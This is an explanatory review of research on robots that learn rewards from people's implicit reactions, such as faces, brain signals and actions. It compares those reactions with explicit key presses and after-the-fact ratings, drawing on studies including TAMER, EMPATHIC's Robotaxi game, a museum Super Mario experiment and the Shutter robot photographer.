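# Inferring rewards from people's reactions to a robot, and checking them against explicit ratings

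## Why learn from people's reactions to a robot, and why check them against ratings?

A robot that learns from implicit human feedback changes its behaviour according to how people react to it. People scowl at a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under a chair and smile when it finds its way out, mostly without meaning to tell the machine anything. Researchers in human-robot interaction record these reactions with cameras and other sensors and try to infer how well the person thinks the robot is doing.

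Learning from people's reactions appeals most when success is a matter of taste. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies robot learning at Yale University, gives the example of making a pizza. Some people want the cheese on top, where it goes crisp, and others want it under the meat and vegetables. A programmer can't know this beforehand, so the robot has to find out from the person it works with. People tire of answering questions, so the robot could watch their faces instead. Facial expressions are only indirect evidence of people's opinions, so some researchers also collect ratings from the same people and compare the two.

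### Policy, reward and return

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine tries out actions, receives numbers that score them, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to high scores. Each number is a reward: it says how good one action or event was. The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action in a given situation. Learning means changing the policy so that the total reward goes up, and researchers call that total the return:

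G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A robot photographer might turn its head away from the person in front of it (reward −1), then tell a joke (+1), then take a good picture (+5). With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.95, so the sequence is good overall despite its poor first step. With γ = 0.5 the return drops to −1 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 0.75, because the later rewards are discounted more.

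In a video game, the rewards can come from the score. A photographer's manners have no such score, so a person has to supply the rewards in some way.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement of the robot that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating or a key press. Implicit feedback is information about the robot's behaviour that a person gives without meaning to, such as a facial expression or a glance. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction, in which explicit feedback is consciously given and can be used directly to estimate reward, while implicit feedback needs some processing first. Implicit feedback need not be visible. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move objects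 around obstacles from rewards decoded from a person's brain responses.

The two kinds of feedback differ in whether the person intends them, so the same smile can be either kind. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train a video-game character by pressing keys. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train it, although only the key presses did. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, and their faces predicted their key presses more accurately than other visitors' faces did. An expression made for the machine is closer to a key press than to a reaction, and accuracy on such expressions may not carry over to people who are simply going about a task.

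People gave agents rewards directly before researchers tried to infer rewards from faces. In 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (*Cobot*) released a software agent into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where users could type "reward" or "punish" at it. The agent also counted a typed hug or spank as a weaker reward or punishment. Thomaz and Breazeal then let a human trainer add to the ordinary rewards in a simulated kitchen. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) dropped the ordinary reward. Its system, TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects. Facial expressions had come into use shortly before TAMER. According to a review by Li and colleagues,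 Broekens converted a watcher's expressions into fixed numbers and added them to a robot's ordinary reward. The robot learned significantly faster than one without them, but the system needed nine stickers on the watcher's face. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon and colleagues, 2016) combined the emotional tone and engagement in children's faces into a reward for a tutoring robot. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a model on the faces of watchers who had not been asked to teach.

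### What explicit feedback costs

Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*, list three drawbacks of explicit feedback: it takes deliberate effort, it can interrupt the interaction, and people may give less of it over time. Candon saw the first two when people played Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot. They could press keys to tell the robot how it was doing, but she told AIhub that they gave little feedback because they were busy playing.

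Such feedback can be sparse, as it was for Cobot. Over five months the agent took 63,123 actions on its own, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. The two users with the clearest preferences, which the agent did learn, gave feedback less often as the experiment went on. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users stop giving feedback, so the average reward fell even while the agent was learning. A silent trainer may be content or may have stopped paying attention, so TAMER skips its update when no signal arrives.

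Feedback does not always dwindle, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to fall off. Participants said in interviews that they gave more once they realised it was helping. They also had nothing else to do, and their pay depended on how well the robot baked. People probably keep giving feedback when teaching is their main task and stop when it competes with another task, as it ordinarily does for someone who lives or works with a robot.

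In the same experiment, people used key presses to encourage and guide the robot as well as to judge it, so the presses should not be treated as pure judgements. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most participants were already giving mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as guidance about what to pick up next, since an empty bowl on a shelf is no achievement.

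### Why a laugh is hard to read

Reacting to a robot takes no extra effort from the person, but the reactions are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues built a robot photographer that sometimes looked away on purpose, and had its subjects rate each action on three performance dimensions: proficiency at photography, social appropriateness and entertainment value. Suppose the robot turns its head away just as a subject has settled into a pose, and the subject laughs. The subject might rate the head turn 2 out of 7 for proficiency and 6 out of 7 for entertainment. Both ratings would be sincere, and the laugh would be consistent with both. A robot that counted every laugh as a reward of +1 would learn to look away more often, which is a problem if its job is to take photographs rather than to entertain.

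Laughs and smiles are ambiguous even when only one dimension matters. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. In *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (2015), Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues reviewed 201 videos of situations where something had gone wrong with a robot and found that people often smiled. Some of those smiles may reflect real enjoyment. *Working with Troubles and Failures in Conversation between Humans and Robots*, a 2023 workshop report, describes a later experiment by Giuliani's team in which participants liked a deliberately faulty robot significantly better than a flawless one.

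Reactions in public places are also harder to interpret, because people may be reacting to something other than the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway and recorded 39 interactions. People laughed at 35% of the robot's errors and smiled at 60%. They also laughed outside errors in 33% of the interactions and smiled outside errors in 62%. The first two figures are shares of errors and the last two are shares of interactions, so they do not give a false-alarm rate, but they do show that a laugh or a smile alone is a poor sign that something has gone wrong. Friends, passers-by and phones, rather than the robot, set off many of these reactions. Candon had met the same problem in an earlier online game study. One player looked confused and upset, which would have passed for criticism of her computer teammate if the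 recording of the game had not shown that she had just lost a life.

The timing of reactions is also a problem. In the coffee study, people first reacted an average of 18.81 seconds after they could have recognised the error. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average, so no fixed correction for delay would work. People may also react before an event they see coming. If the photographer turns away and then tells a joke, a late laugh at the head turn and a prompt laugh at the joke look the same on camera.

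### From a face to a number

Software has to turn a laugh into numbers before anyone can compare it with a rating. These numbers usually measure facial action units, which are coded movements of facial muscle groups, such as raising the lip corners or lowering the brows. OpenFace 2.0, an open-source program that many of these studies use, estimates head position, gaze direction and the intensity of each action unit in each video frame. In the photographer study, the intensities ran from 0 (no activation) to 5 (maximum). At 30 frames a second, a two-second laugh produces 60 sets of values, which Zhang and colleagues condensed by keeping the highest and lowest value of each feature over a run of frames. Action units describe muscle movements rather than feelings, so a high value for the lip corners shows that they rose but not why.

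Researchers can also add the values together as a rough measure of how expressive a face is. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) did this for 72 Space Invaders players at the moments when the robot's spaceship crossed to the player's side of the screen. Faces were more active during these visits in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth, so reactions may fade much as key presses do. The comparison is imperfect because the robot made three visits per game in the earlier pair and a single late visit in the later pair.

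A reaction model takes such features as input and predicts, for example, a rating. Researchers commonly measure its accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings in points of the rating scale. If a person rated three actions 2, 6 and 5 and the model predicted 4, 5 and 5, the distances are 2, 1 and 0, and the mean absolute error is 1 point. Whether 1 point is good depends on how much the ratings vary. If every rating is either 5 or 6, a program that always predicts 5.5 will be off by only half a point, even though it ignores people's reactions.

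### Three comparisons

"Checking reactions" can mean several things, and success at one kind of check is easy to mistake for success at another.

A researcher can compare a reaction with the person's own rating of the same moment. For example, the rating can help check whether a person's laugh at the robot's head turn matches what they thought of it. The rating is an opinion, which is the right standard if the aim is a robot that suits that person.

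A researcher can instead compare the reaction with something fixed independently of the person's opinion, either a known reward that the experimenter set in advance or an actual error by the robot. This standard can differ from the person's opinion. Stiber and colleagues designed the coffee robot to grip a cup tightly and to grab two cups at once, but some customers took these actions for mistakes. A frown at the tight grip would match the customer's opinion but count as a false alarm in a test of error detection. Conversely, a model might learn that people laugh whenever the photographer makes a mistake. It could then detect mistakes very well but be unable to tell the subjects who minded from those who were delighted. Known rewards also require that people care about them, so Cui and colleagues paid their watchers in proportion to what the robot or game character earned. The photographer's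 subject has no such stake, and a model that works on paid watchers may not work on her.

The last comparison sets a person's ratings of single actions against the same person's rating of the whole task, without using reactions. A learning robot maximises the sum of its rewards, so if per-action ratings are to serve as rewards, their sum should rise and fall with the overall rating. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding up each subject's ratings of the photographer's actions and correlating the totals with the ratings of the finished task. Agreement shows that a person's ratings are consistent with one another, but it is not evidence that their face reveals those ratings.

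A subject's total rating also doesn't show whether the robot did its task well. Suppose a subject rates the four actions in one sitting 2, 5, 6, 6 and those in another 6, 6, 5, 2. Both sets of ratings add up to 19. But if the 2 is the rating for the head turn, the robot in the second sitting looked away just before it took the picture, which may well show the wall. Zhang and colleagues observed cases in which actions close to the photograph affected task performance more than earlier ones. A model that perfectly predicted all eight ratings from the subject's face would still give the two sittings the same undiscounted return, so a robot that learned from it would have no reason to prefer the sitting that ended with a usable photograph.

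## How is a reaction turned into an estimate of reward?

The simplest way to turn reactions into rewards is to write the conversion by hand, for example +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. Real reactions fit such a rule only loosely. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people teaching a robot by demonstration smiled and nodded at correct behaviour, and frowned or looked away at mistakes. But some people were far more expressive than others, and some reactions didn't match what the robot had done. The alternative is to learn the conversion from recordings for which the right answer is available from another source. It takes seven steps:

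1. Let a robot or game character act according to a policy that makes mistakes.
2. Film the person who is watching or teaching it.
3. Turn each video frame into numbers, such as the intensities of facial action units.
4. Cut out a window of frames around each event.
5. Attach a target value to each window, which is the answer the model should learn to give.
6. Train a reaction model on the windows and their targets.
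7. Feed new reactions to the model and use its predictions as rewards.

The policy in step 1 has to be deliberately bad so that people are sometimes disappointed and the model can learn what disappointment looks like. Studies differ most in step 5, where the target can be a known reward, a key press made at the time, or a rating that the person gives later while reviewing a recording (self-annotation). Cui and colleagues (2020) used known rewards, and Li and colleagues (2020) used key presses.

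### A taxi game with known rewards

Cui and colleagues built a simple game, Robotaxi, for their method, EMPATHIC. A bus drives around an eight-by-eight grid and can go straight, turn left or turn right. The reward is +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock, −5 for hitting a parked car and 0 for everything else. An object disappears when the bus reaches it, and another of the same type soon appears elsewhere.

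The bus switched at random between three policies. One headed for passengers, another for roadblocks and the third for parked cars, each as if its target were worth +6. The bus chose a policy again after every pickup or crash, and also had a one-in-ten chance of doing so at each time step. It therefore seemed to have a plan but sometimes changed course abruptly, which the researchers hoped would provoke reactions.

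To make the watchers care how the bus did, the researchers also gave each person $12 in poker chips. Each person paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each of three sessions, gained or lost chips according to what the bus earned, and exchanged the chips for a gift card at the end. People could choose their vehicle, although the choice changed only its appearance, and they drove the bus themselves in a practice session to learn the game. The researchers told them that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes" and nothing more about the purpose. Seventeen people took part, mostly computer science students, with an average age of 20, and they watched in an isolated room.

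Before settling on a model, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from every participant, with the objects disguised as coloured squares, and guessed from the participant's face which colour was worth most and which least. They scored the guesses with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the number of pairs ranked in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Three objects make three pairs, so a perfect guess scores 1, one wrong pair gives 1/3, and random guessing averages 0. The six researchers averaged 0.21, ranging from −0.18 to 0.57. After they corrected for running six tests, only the best score was statistically significantly above chance. The faces evidently held some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers could not read much of it.

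### From video to features

OpenFace 2.0 supplied the action units and the position and angle of the head. Because people sat differently in front of the camera, the researchers subtracted a running average from the head measurements, which left only the movement. Nods and shakes are rhythmic, so the researchers also used a Fourier transform (a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies) to measure how fast the head was oscillating. Finally, they merged each run of consecutive frames into one, keeping the highest value of each feature. This gave the model far fewer numbers to process without losing brief expressions such as a quick frown.

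Two of the researchers then watched the videos without seeing the game and marked when each smile, pout, eyebrow raise, frown, nod, head shake and eye-roll began and ended. They also marked whether each gesture looked positive, negative or neutral. As an auxiliary task during training, the model had to predict these labels as well as the reward. This was meant to help it focus on meaningful movements when it had only 17 people to learn from. Once trained, the model needs only the video to estimate the reward.

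In the labels, frowns tended to follow bad events and nods to follow good ones, most often about a second and a half later. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but had no strong connection with either kind of event, so the hand-written rule of +1 for a smile would have failed here. The gestures after a roadblock also looked much like those after a parked car, although the penalty for one was five times the penalty for the other.

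### Which seconds belong to which event?

A window must be long enough to catch a slow reaction and short enough to exclude the reaction to the next event. In Robotaxi, gestures were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Gestures can begin before an event because a watcher can see it coming, as when the bus is heading toward a parked car.

Cui and colleagues used random search to choose a window within that range. They trained models with many combinations of window and other settings, and kept the combination with the lowest average error on recordings left out of training. The chosen window started at the event and ran for twelve merged frames after it. It left out anticipatory reactions, perhaps because the seconds before one event often contain the reaction to the previous one. Because the system has to wait for the window to end before it can judge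 the event, a robot learning live is always a few seconds behind.

Key presses lag too, because a person needs time to judge an action and reach for the key. TAMER, which Li and colleagues used, doesn't pick a single action to blame or credit. It spreads each press over several recent time steps, according to how probable each delay is:

credit for a time step = ∫ f(x) dx

Here f is the probability density of the delay, and the integral runs over the delays for which that step is the target of the press. Suppose that time steps last 0.5 seconds, and that the chance of a press coming within 0.5 seconds of the action is 30%, between 0.5 and 1 second after it 60%, and between 1 and 1.5 seconds after it 10%. A press worth +1 then adds 0.3 to the latest step, 0.6 to the one before and 0.1 to the one before that.

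Both solutions depend on delays being short and fairly regular, so they suit a person staring at a game but not the customers of the hallway coffee robot, who took almost 19 seconds on average to react to an error. The delay may also change as the robot learns. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites its authors' earlier finding that people step in sooner, sometimes needlessly, when a robot appears more competent. Those were deliberate corrections, but if facial reactions behave the same way, a time window chosen for a clumsy robot will fit less well as the robot improves.

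### What the model learned to predict

The reaction model was a small neural network. For each window, it estimated the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5. Training penalised it for putting too little probability on the true reward, with an extra penalty for getting the sign wrong. Without the extra penalty, training would have penalised mistaking a parked car for a passenger no more than mistaking it for a roadblock.

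The researchers deliberately left the state of the game and the bus's action out of the input. A model that depends only on the face can in principle be used for another task, even one without a bus or a grid. However, it cannot filter out a frown that has nothing to do with the game.

The model also learned only from moments when the bus hit or picked up something. Cui and colleagues tried more ambitious targets, including whether each action was the best one available, how much better it was than the bus's usual behaviour, and how surprising it was. All these models overfitted, learning the training recordings but doing no better on new ones than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect that windows for neighbouring time steps are nearly identical but have different targets, which gives the model contradictory examples. EMPATHIC can therefore estimate what a distinct event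 was worth if the system already knows when it happened. It cannot grade every move, so a robot could not use it to find out that an early turn caused a later crash.

### Updating a belief after one reaction

A single prediction from a face is too unreliable to use directly as a reward. EMPATHIC instead keeps a belief about which object is worth what. Three rewards can be assigned to three objects in six ways, called reward rankings, and the system gives each ranking a probability. After each event it updates them by a form of Bayes' rule:

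P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Here m is a ranking, q is the event and x is the reaction. Each ranking assigns a reward to the event. The ranking's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the model's probability for that reward.

In an example with invented numbers, the bus hits a parked car, the watcher winces, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.5 to −5. Every ranking starts with a probability of 1/6. The system multiplies the rankings that make a parked car worth −5 by 0.5, those that make it −1 by 0.3, and those that make it +6 by 0.2, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Next the bus picks up a passenger, and the model assigns 0.6 to +6 and 0.2 to each penalty.

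| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the crash | After the pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

After the reaction to the crash, two rankings are tied at a probability of 0.25, because disliking parked cars doesn't show whether the person prefers passengers or roadblocks. The second reaction breaks the tie. The bus then drives as if the most probable ranking were true, so it heads for passengers, and the system uses the reactions to this new behaviour to update its belief again.

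Cui and colleagues derive the update by assuming that the overall mix of reactions is the same whichever ranking is true. That may not hold, because a watcher who hates what the bus keeps doing will probably frown more overall. Multiplying the probabilities also treats every reaction as new evidence, although a bad mood can last through several events.

The estimate also depends on the starting belief. The researchers ran the update on recorded reactions with six different starting beliefs, and it found the true ranking with four of them. It performed worst when the starting belief put 90% probability on the ranking that swaps the two penalties, which fits the observation that reactions to the two kinds of crash looked alike.

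### Three tests of EMPATHIC

In the first test, the model ranked the three objects using recordings it had not been trained on, one episode from each of the same 17 people. Its rankings were significantly better than random guessing (p = 0.0024). They were still better than chance without the gesture labels, but less clearly (p = 0.0207), so the labels seem helpful but not essential. Performance varied from person to person, and the people on whom the model did poorly were mostly those whose faces the researchers had also found hard to read.

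The researchers also let the bus learn live from ten people who were not in the training data. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus earned more than a random policy would. In seven, the system ended up favouring rankings that put passengers first, which lead to the best behaviour. Two of the six possible rankings do this, so guessing would succeed in about a third of sessions. The system settled confidently on passengers in only three sessions. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran this test in their own homes with unpaid friends who had no practice drive. They suspect that these changes made the results worse, since an unpaid watcher has less reason to care about the bus. But friends may have been unusually willing to react. The ten informal sessions show that live learning can work in a small game, but they give little evidence of how reliably it does.

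The last test used reactions to a real robot. Fourteen of the 17 participants had also watched a robot arm sort objects on a table. The arm earned $2 when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. Each person saw seven of eight movements, each lasting less than 20 seconds. The Robotaxi window was too short for these movements, so the researchers used the model to score how positive the face looked at each moment and averaged the scores over the whole movement. They then averaged across people to rank the eight movements. The ranking agreed fairly well with what the movements had earned (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

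This is the most striking of the three results, because the model had learned from reactions to a cartoon bus and was not retrained on the arm. It is also easy to overrate, because the model had already been trained on these people's faces and the average scores were close together (from 0.045 to 0.163). The 0.70 also combines fourteen watchers, while a robot in a kitchen has only one or two.

### Key presses as the standard

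Li and colleagues took their targets from the key presses of their museum visitors, aged 6 to 72. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to teach the hero of a Super Mario game by pressing one key for approval (+1) and another for disapproval (−1). They did this in groups of up to four, usually family or friends, with each person at a separate table. The researchers excluded 63 of the 561 participants, for reasons such as misunderstanding the instructions or pressing keys at random, which left 498.

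The experiment varied whether visitors were told that their facial expressions would help train the character, and whether they saw a leaderboard comparing their character's score with others in their group. Reading faces in real time in a busy museum was too difficult, so only the key presses actually trained the character.

Afterwards the researchers cut out two seconds of video around each press, one second before and one after. They chose this length because most genuine emotional expressions last between half a second and four seconds, and because it showed the largest differences between the groups. They then trained a neural network to classify each press as positive or negative from the face alone. They used about 207,000 presses for training, split almost evenly between positive and negative, and always tested the network on people who were not in its training data.

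| Told to use their face? | Leaderboard? | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 109 | 66% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 70% |
| No | Yes | 135 | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 154 | 78% |

Random guessing was 50% or 51% accurate in every group. Telling people to use their faces raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, and the leaderboard raised it by seven or eight. Almost all of the leaderboard's benefit came from positive presses. Among people who had no instruction about their faces, accuracy rose from 62% to 75% on positive presses and from 69% to 70% on negative ones. Competing visitors may have shown more pleasure at the character's successes, or they may have been enjoying the contest with their relatives.

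Li and colleagues then simulated training the character from faces. They replayed each training session, replaced every key press with the network's prediction, and tested the resulting policy. In three of the four groups, the character did only a little better than one trained on random feedback. In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, it reached about 10 points, compared with roughly 20 when trained on the true key presses in the same plus-or-minus form. Li and colleagues call these scores close, although the first is only about half the second. Both are low for a game in which finishing a level earns 100 points. When the paper's first author trained the character with key presses on the easiest level, it reached 120.

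Misread faces were one problem, and changes in what the trainers taught were another. All the simulated characters improved at first and then got worse, because trainers moved on from teaching them to run to the right, which finishes the level, to teaching behaviors such as picking up mushrooms, which earns nothing. Characters trained on the original key presses recovered, since TAMER weights each press when spreading it over time steps. Those trained only on pluses and minuses did not recover, even when all the signs were correct. A reaction model that predicts only "good" or "bad" would therefore fall short here even if it never made a mistake, so Li and colleagues suggest predicting a graded reward instead.

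The simulation was also easier than real learning in one way, because the network made predictions only at moments when someone had pressed a key. A robot with only a camera would have to work out for itself when there was something to judge. The simulation was harder in another way, because the character's moves came from the original recordings and did not change in response to the predicted feedback.

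### Is an instructed smile still implicit?

A smile made to train a game character is explicit feedback, and Li and colleagues described it that way to visitors. But Li, Dibeklioglu and colleagues' 2016 abstract about the same 561 visitors is titled *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*. Cui, Zhang and colleagues' short 2021 paper, *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, lists the museum experiment among studies that explicitly asked people to teach with their faces.

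Each description fits about half the data, because 254 of the 498 visitors had been told that their faces would count and 244 had not. The 66% and 73% figures are the ones that apply to implicit feedback, because they come from visitors who thought that only their key presses mattered. The 78% and the best simulated learner come from people who were partly performing, and who moved their mouths, cheeks and foreheads more than comparable visitors did. The 78% is therefore a poor basis for predicting how well a robot could read the reactions of someone who is cooking dinner.

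Even the uninstructed visitors were teaching, and they probably paid closer attention to the character than people usually pay to a robot. The Robotaxi watchers had no teaching role, so their reactions are a clearer example of implicit feedback, but they knew a camera was recording them and had money at stake.

### What each calibration assumes, and what came next

Calibrating against known rewards assumes that the person wants what the experimenter scored. The poker chips made this plausible in Robotaxi, but a watcher's feelings don't depend only on money. Someone may find a crash funny, or be more annoyed when the bus turns away from a passenger at the last moment, an event worth 0. Reactions also depend on what people expect, so the tenth crash may no longer make them wince. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores such changes, and in the later REACT datasets Candon and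 colleagues found preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction affects how its reactions should be interpreted. The problem is more basic when success is a matter of taste, because nobody can fix in advance what cheese on top of a pizza is worth to a stranger. A model that learns from known rewards then has to be trained on another task, and applying it to pizza assumes that people look much the same when they get the wrong pizza as when they lose a dollar.

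Calibrating against key presses avoids deciding for people what they want, but it assumes that pressing a key does not change a person's facial expression. This is doubtful, because someone about to press has just made up their mind and may look more decided than someone who merely notices a mistake. The method also collects no examples from people who react but don't press, who are the people whose faces a robot would need to read. It also treats each press as a judgement of what just happened, but people also press to encourage or guide the robot. Self-annotation avoids key presses during the interaction by asking people for their judgements afterwards, but it relies on memory and hindsight.

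Both studies are now six years old, so their accuracies are not a good measure of what current software can infer from a face. Some researchers have since inferred reward from other implicit signals, such as brain responses. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* used these to train a simulated arm about as well as a detailed hand-written reward did. Others predict people's opinions directly. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) describes a model that estimates how competent a moving robot seems to people and what they think it intends. Using the model to generate alternative behaviour for robots that were navigating badly raised their perceived competence by 83%.

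Candon took a third approach, combining implicit feedback with explicit feedback. In her online game study, players' faces predicted fairly well which behaviour they preferred in a teammate, but she told AIhub that she began combining the two because learning from implicit feedback alone was "just so hard". *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without using faces. A robot passes ingredients to a person who is making a pizza, and treats what the person does with them as implicit feedback. It assumes that people usually choose actions that suit their preferences, so if the person adds the cheese before the sauce, it infers that they like that order. It combines this evidence with presses of a "good" or "bad" button.

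In 100 simulated collaborations, the robot estimated the person's preferences more accurately from buttons and actions together (an error of 0.15) than from buttons alone (0.25) or actions alone (0.24). With 21 real people, the errors were much larger, at 0.85, 1.01 and 0.91 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also calculated how often a robot acting on each estimate would have gone against the person's wishes. This was 47% of the robot's actions with buttons alone, 36% with both sources and 33% with the person's actions alone. By this measure, the buttons added little or nothing to what the robot learned from what people did with the food.

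## How can people rate the robot's actions after the interaction?

With self-annotation, people don't have to press keys while they are busy with a robot, but rating a recording afterwards is also work. Zhang and colleagues used their robot photographer to find out how to organise the rating so that it takes little effort.

Researchers often ask outsiders to do the rating instead. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026), three trained annotators watched videos of people with a robot and rated how much rapport each person appeared to feel. This spares participants the work of rating, but the annotators rely on much the same evidence that a reaction model will later use. If someone smiles politely at a robot that annoys them, the annotators and the model may make the same mistake, which only that person can correct.

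### A photographer that makes bad choices on purpose

The robot, Shutter, is a small tabletop arm that carries a screen with a face on it and a camera on top. Its eyes follow the person sitting at the desk. Before each photo, it performed four actions from six possible types: centring the person's face in the picture, turning its head away, moving to a preset pose, telling a joke, telling the person to smile, and telling them to relax. A weighted random draw chose the actions so that a steady share would be unhelpful. No type could occur more than twice in a row, because repetition might bore or confuse people. Participants didn't know about the draw.

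Forty people, mostly university students, each had two interactions with Shutter, and each interaction consisted of three photos. The researchers had recruited 46 but lost six sessions to technical problems and departures from the script. Participants received $20 for 45 minutes to an hour.

Participants rated the robot in ELAN, a video annotation program that linguists often use. ELAN shows a timeline under the video, divided into rows. The first row already showed Shutter's actions, and the second showed its spoken lines. Participants entered their ratings of proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment value in the other three. A 1 meant that they strongly disagreed that the robot had performed well, and a 7 meant that they strongly agreed. They could replay the recording however they liked.

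The experimenter demonstrated all this before the first photo, so participants knew they would judge the robot. They had no reason to perform for the camera, but they may have watched Shutter more critically than someone who only wanted a picture.

### Four procedures

For each photo, the participant filled in a grid with four columns for the actions and three rows for the dimensions. Half the participants rated one action at a time, scoring the head turn on all three dimensions before going on to the joke. The other half rated one dimension at a time, scoring all four actions on proficiency, then on social appropriateness, and then on entertainment.

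Zhang and colleagues also varied how often people stopped to rate. In one interaction, participants filled in a grid after each photo, and in the other, they filled in all three grids at the end. Combining the two orders with the two frequencies gives four procedures.

Each person kept to one order throughout, with 20 people in each group. Everyone tried both frequencies, and the researchers balanced which came first. Differences between people, such as forgetfulness, therefore affect the comparison of frequencies less than the comparison of orders.

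The researchers expected rating after each photo to disrupt the interaction more, but to reduce workload, memory demands and task difficulty. They also expected rating one dimension at a time to take longer, because people would have to replay the video for each dimension. They had two more hypotheses about models trained on the ratings.

### How much work is it?

Each person rated four actions on three dimensions, which made 12 ratings per photo, 36 per interaction and 72 in total. People who worked by action took 279 seconds on average to rate an interaction, or about 7.7 seconds per rating. People who worked by dimension took 427 seconds, or about 11.9 seconds per rating (p < 0.0001). These times include finding the right moment and watching it again. People working by action could give the head turn three ratings in a row after replaying it, while people working by dimension had to come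 back to it twice, which probably explains most of the extra two and a half minutes.

People also rated faster with practice. The first interaction took 401 seconds to rate and the second took 304, so each person spent almost 12 minutes rating in total. Across the whole study, people spent nearly eight hours giving 2,880 ratings of 960 actions. Machine learning usually needs far more examples, so saving a few seconds on each rating matters.

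The effects of frequency were smaller, except on memory:

| | After each photo | After three photos | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard to remember what happened" (1–7) | 2.08 | 3.15 | < 0.0001 |
| "Difficult to annotate" (1–7) | 2.08 | 2.70 | 0.0038 |
| "Disruptive to the interaction" (1–7) | 2.88 | 2.33 | 0.053 |
| Time for 36 ratings | 341 s | 365 s | 0.04 |

Every average on the rating scale was below its midpoint of 4, so people generally didn't find either version hard or disruptive. Waiting until the end to rate the robot's actions made the interaction about one point harder to remember and added 24 seconds, less than a second per rating.

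The hypothesis about time held. The hypothesis about effort held for memory and difficulty but not for workload, which Zhang and colleagues measured with questions about mental and physical demand, time pressure, stress and success. The hypothesis about disruption did not hold. The difference was in the expected direction but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05).

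The study may also have understated how disruptive the pauses for rating were. The researchers suspect that people minded them less because they expected them from the start. Participants also answered a short survey about the robot's performance after every photo, whichever procedure they were following, so rating at the end still involved interruptions, and the study compared short pauses with longer ones. Filling in a grid took nearly two minutes per photo on average, and people at home might be less patient with a robot that required this after every task.

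The finding about memory fits with what people said in *EgoAsk* (2026), a different kind of study in which they taught a household robot about objects while tidying up. Those who answered the robot's questions during the task could look at what they were doing, and one explained that "the thing is right in my hand". When the robot asked afterwards, people had to reconstruct where they had put things and why, and one went back to the table to inspect an object before answering. Small things that people had put down without thinking were especially hard to recall. Many of a robot's actions may be equally hard to recall, since people pay little attention to a slight turn of its head.

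### Do the recommendations follow from the data?

Zhang and colleagues recommend having people rate as often as possible, to make remembering easier. Their results support this for the two frequencies they compared, but don't show why it helps. Rating after each photo meant both a shorter wait and a smaller batch, 12 ratings at a time instead of 36. Researchers should ask early if the shorter wait matters, but if the ratings improved because of the smaller batch, they could wait until the end and let people take breaks. The results also don't justify pausing after every action. At 7.7 seconds per rating, Shutter would have had to stop for about 23 seconds after each joke or head turn, and participants would have been reacting to the questionnaire as much as to the robot.

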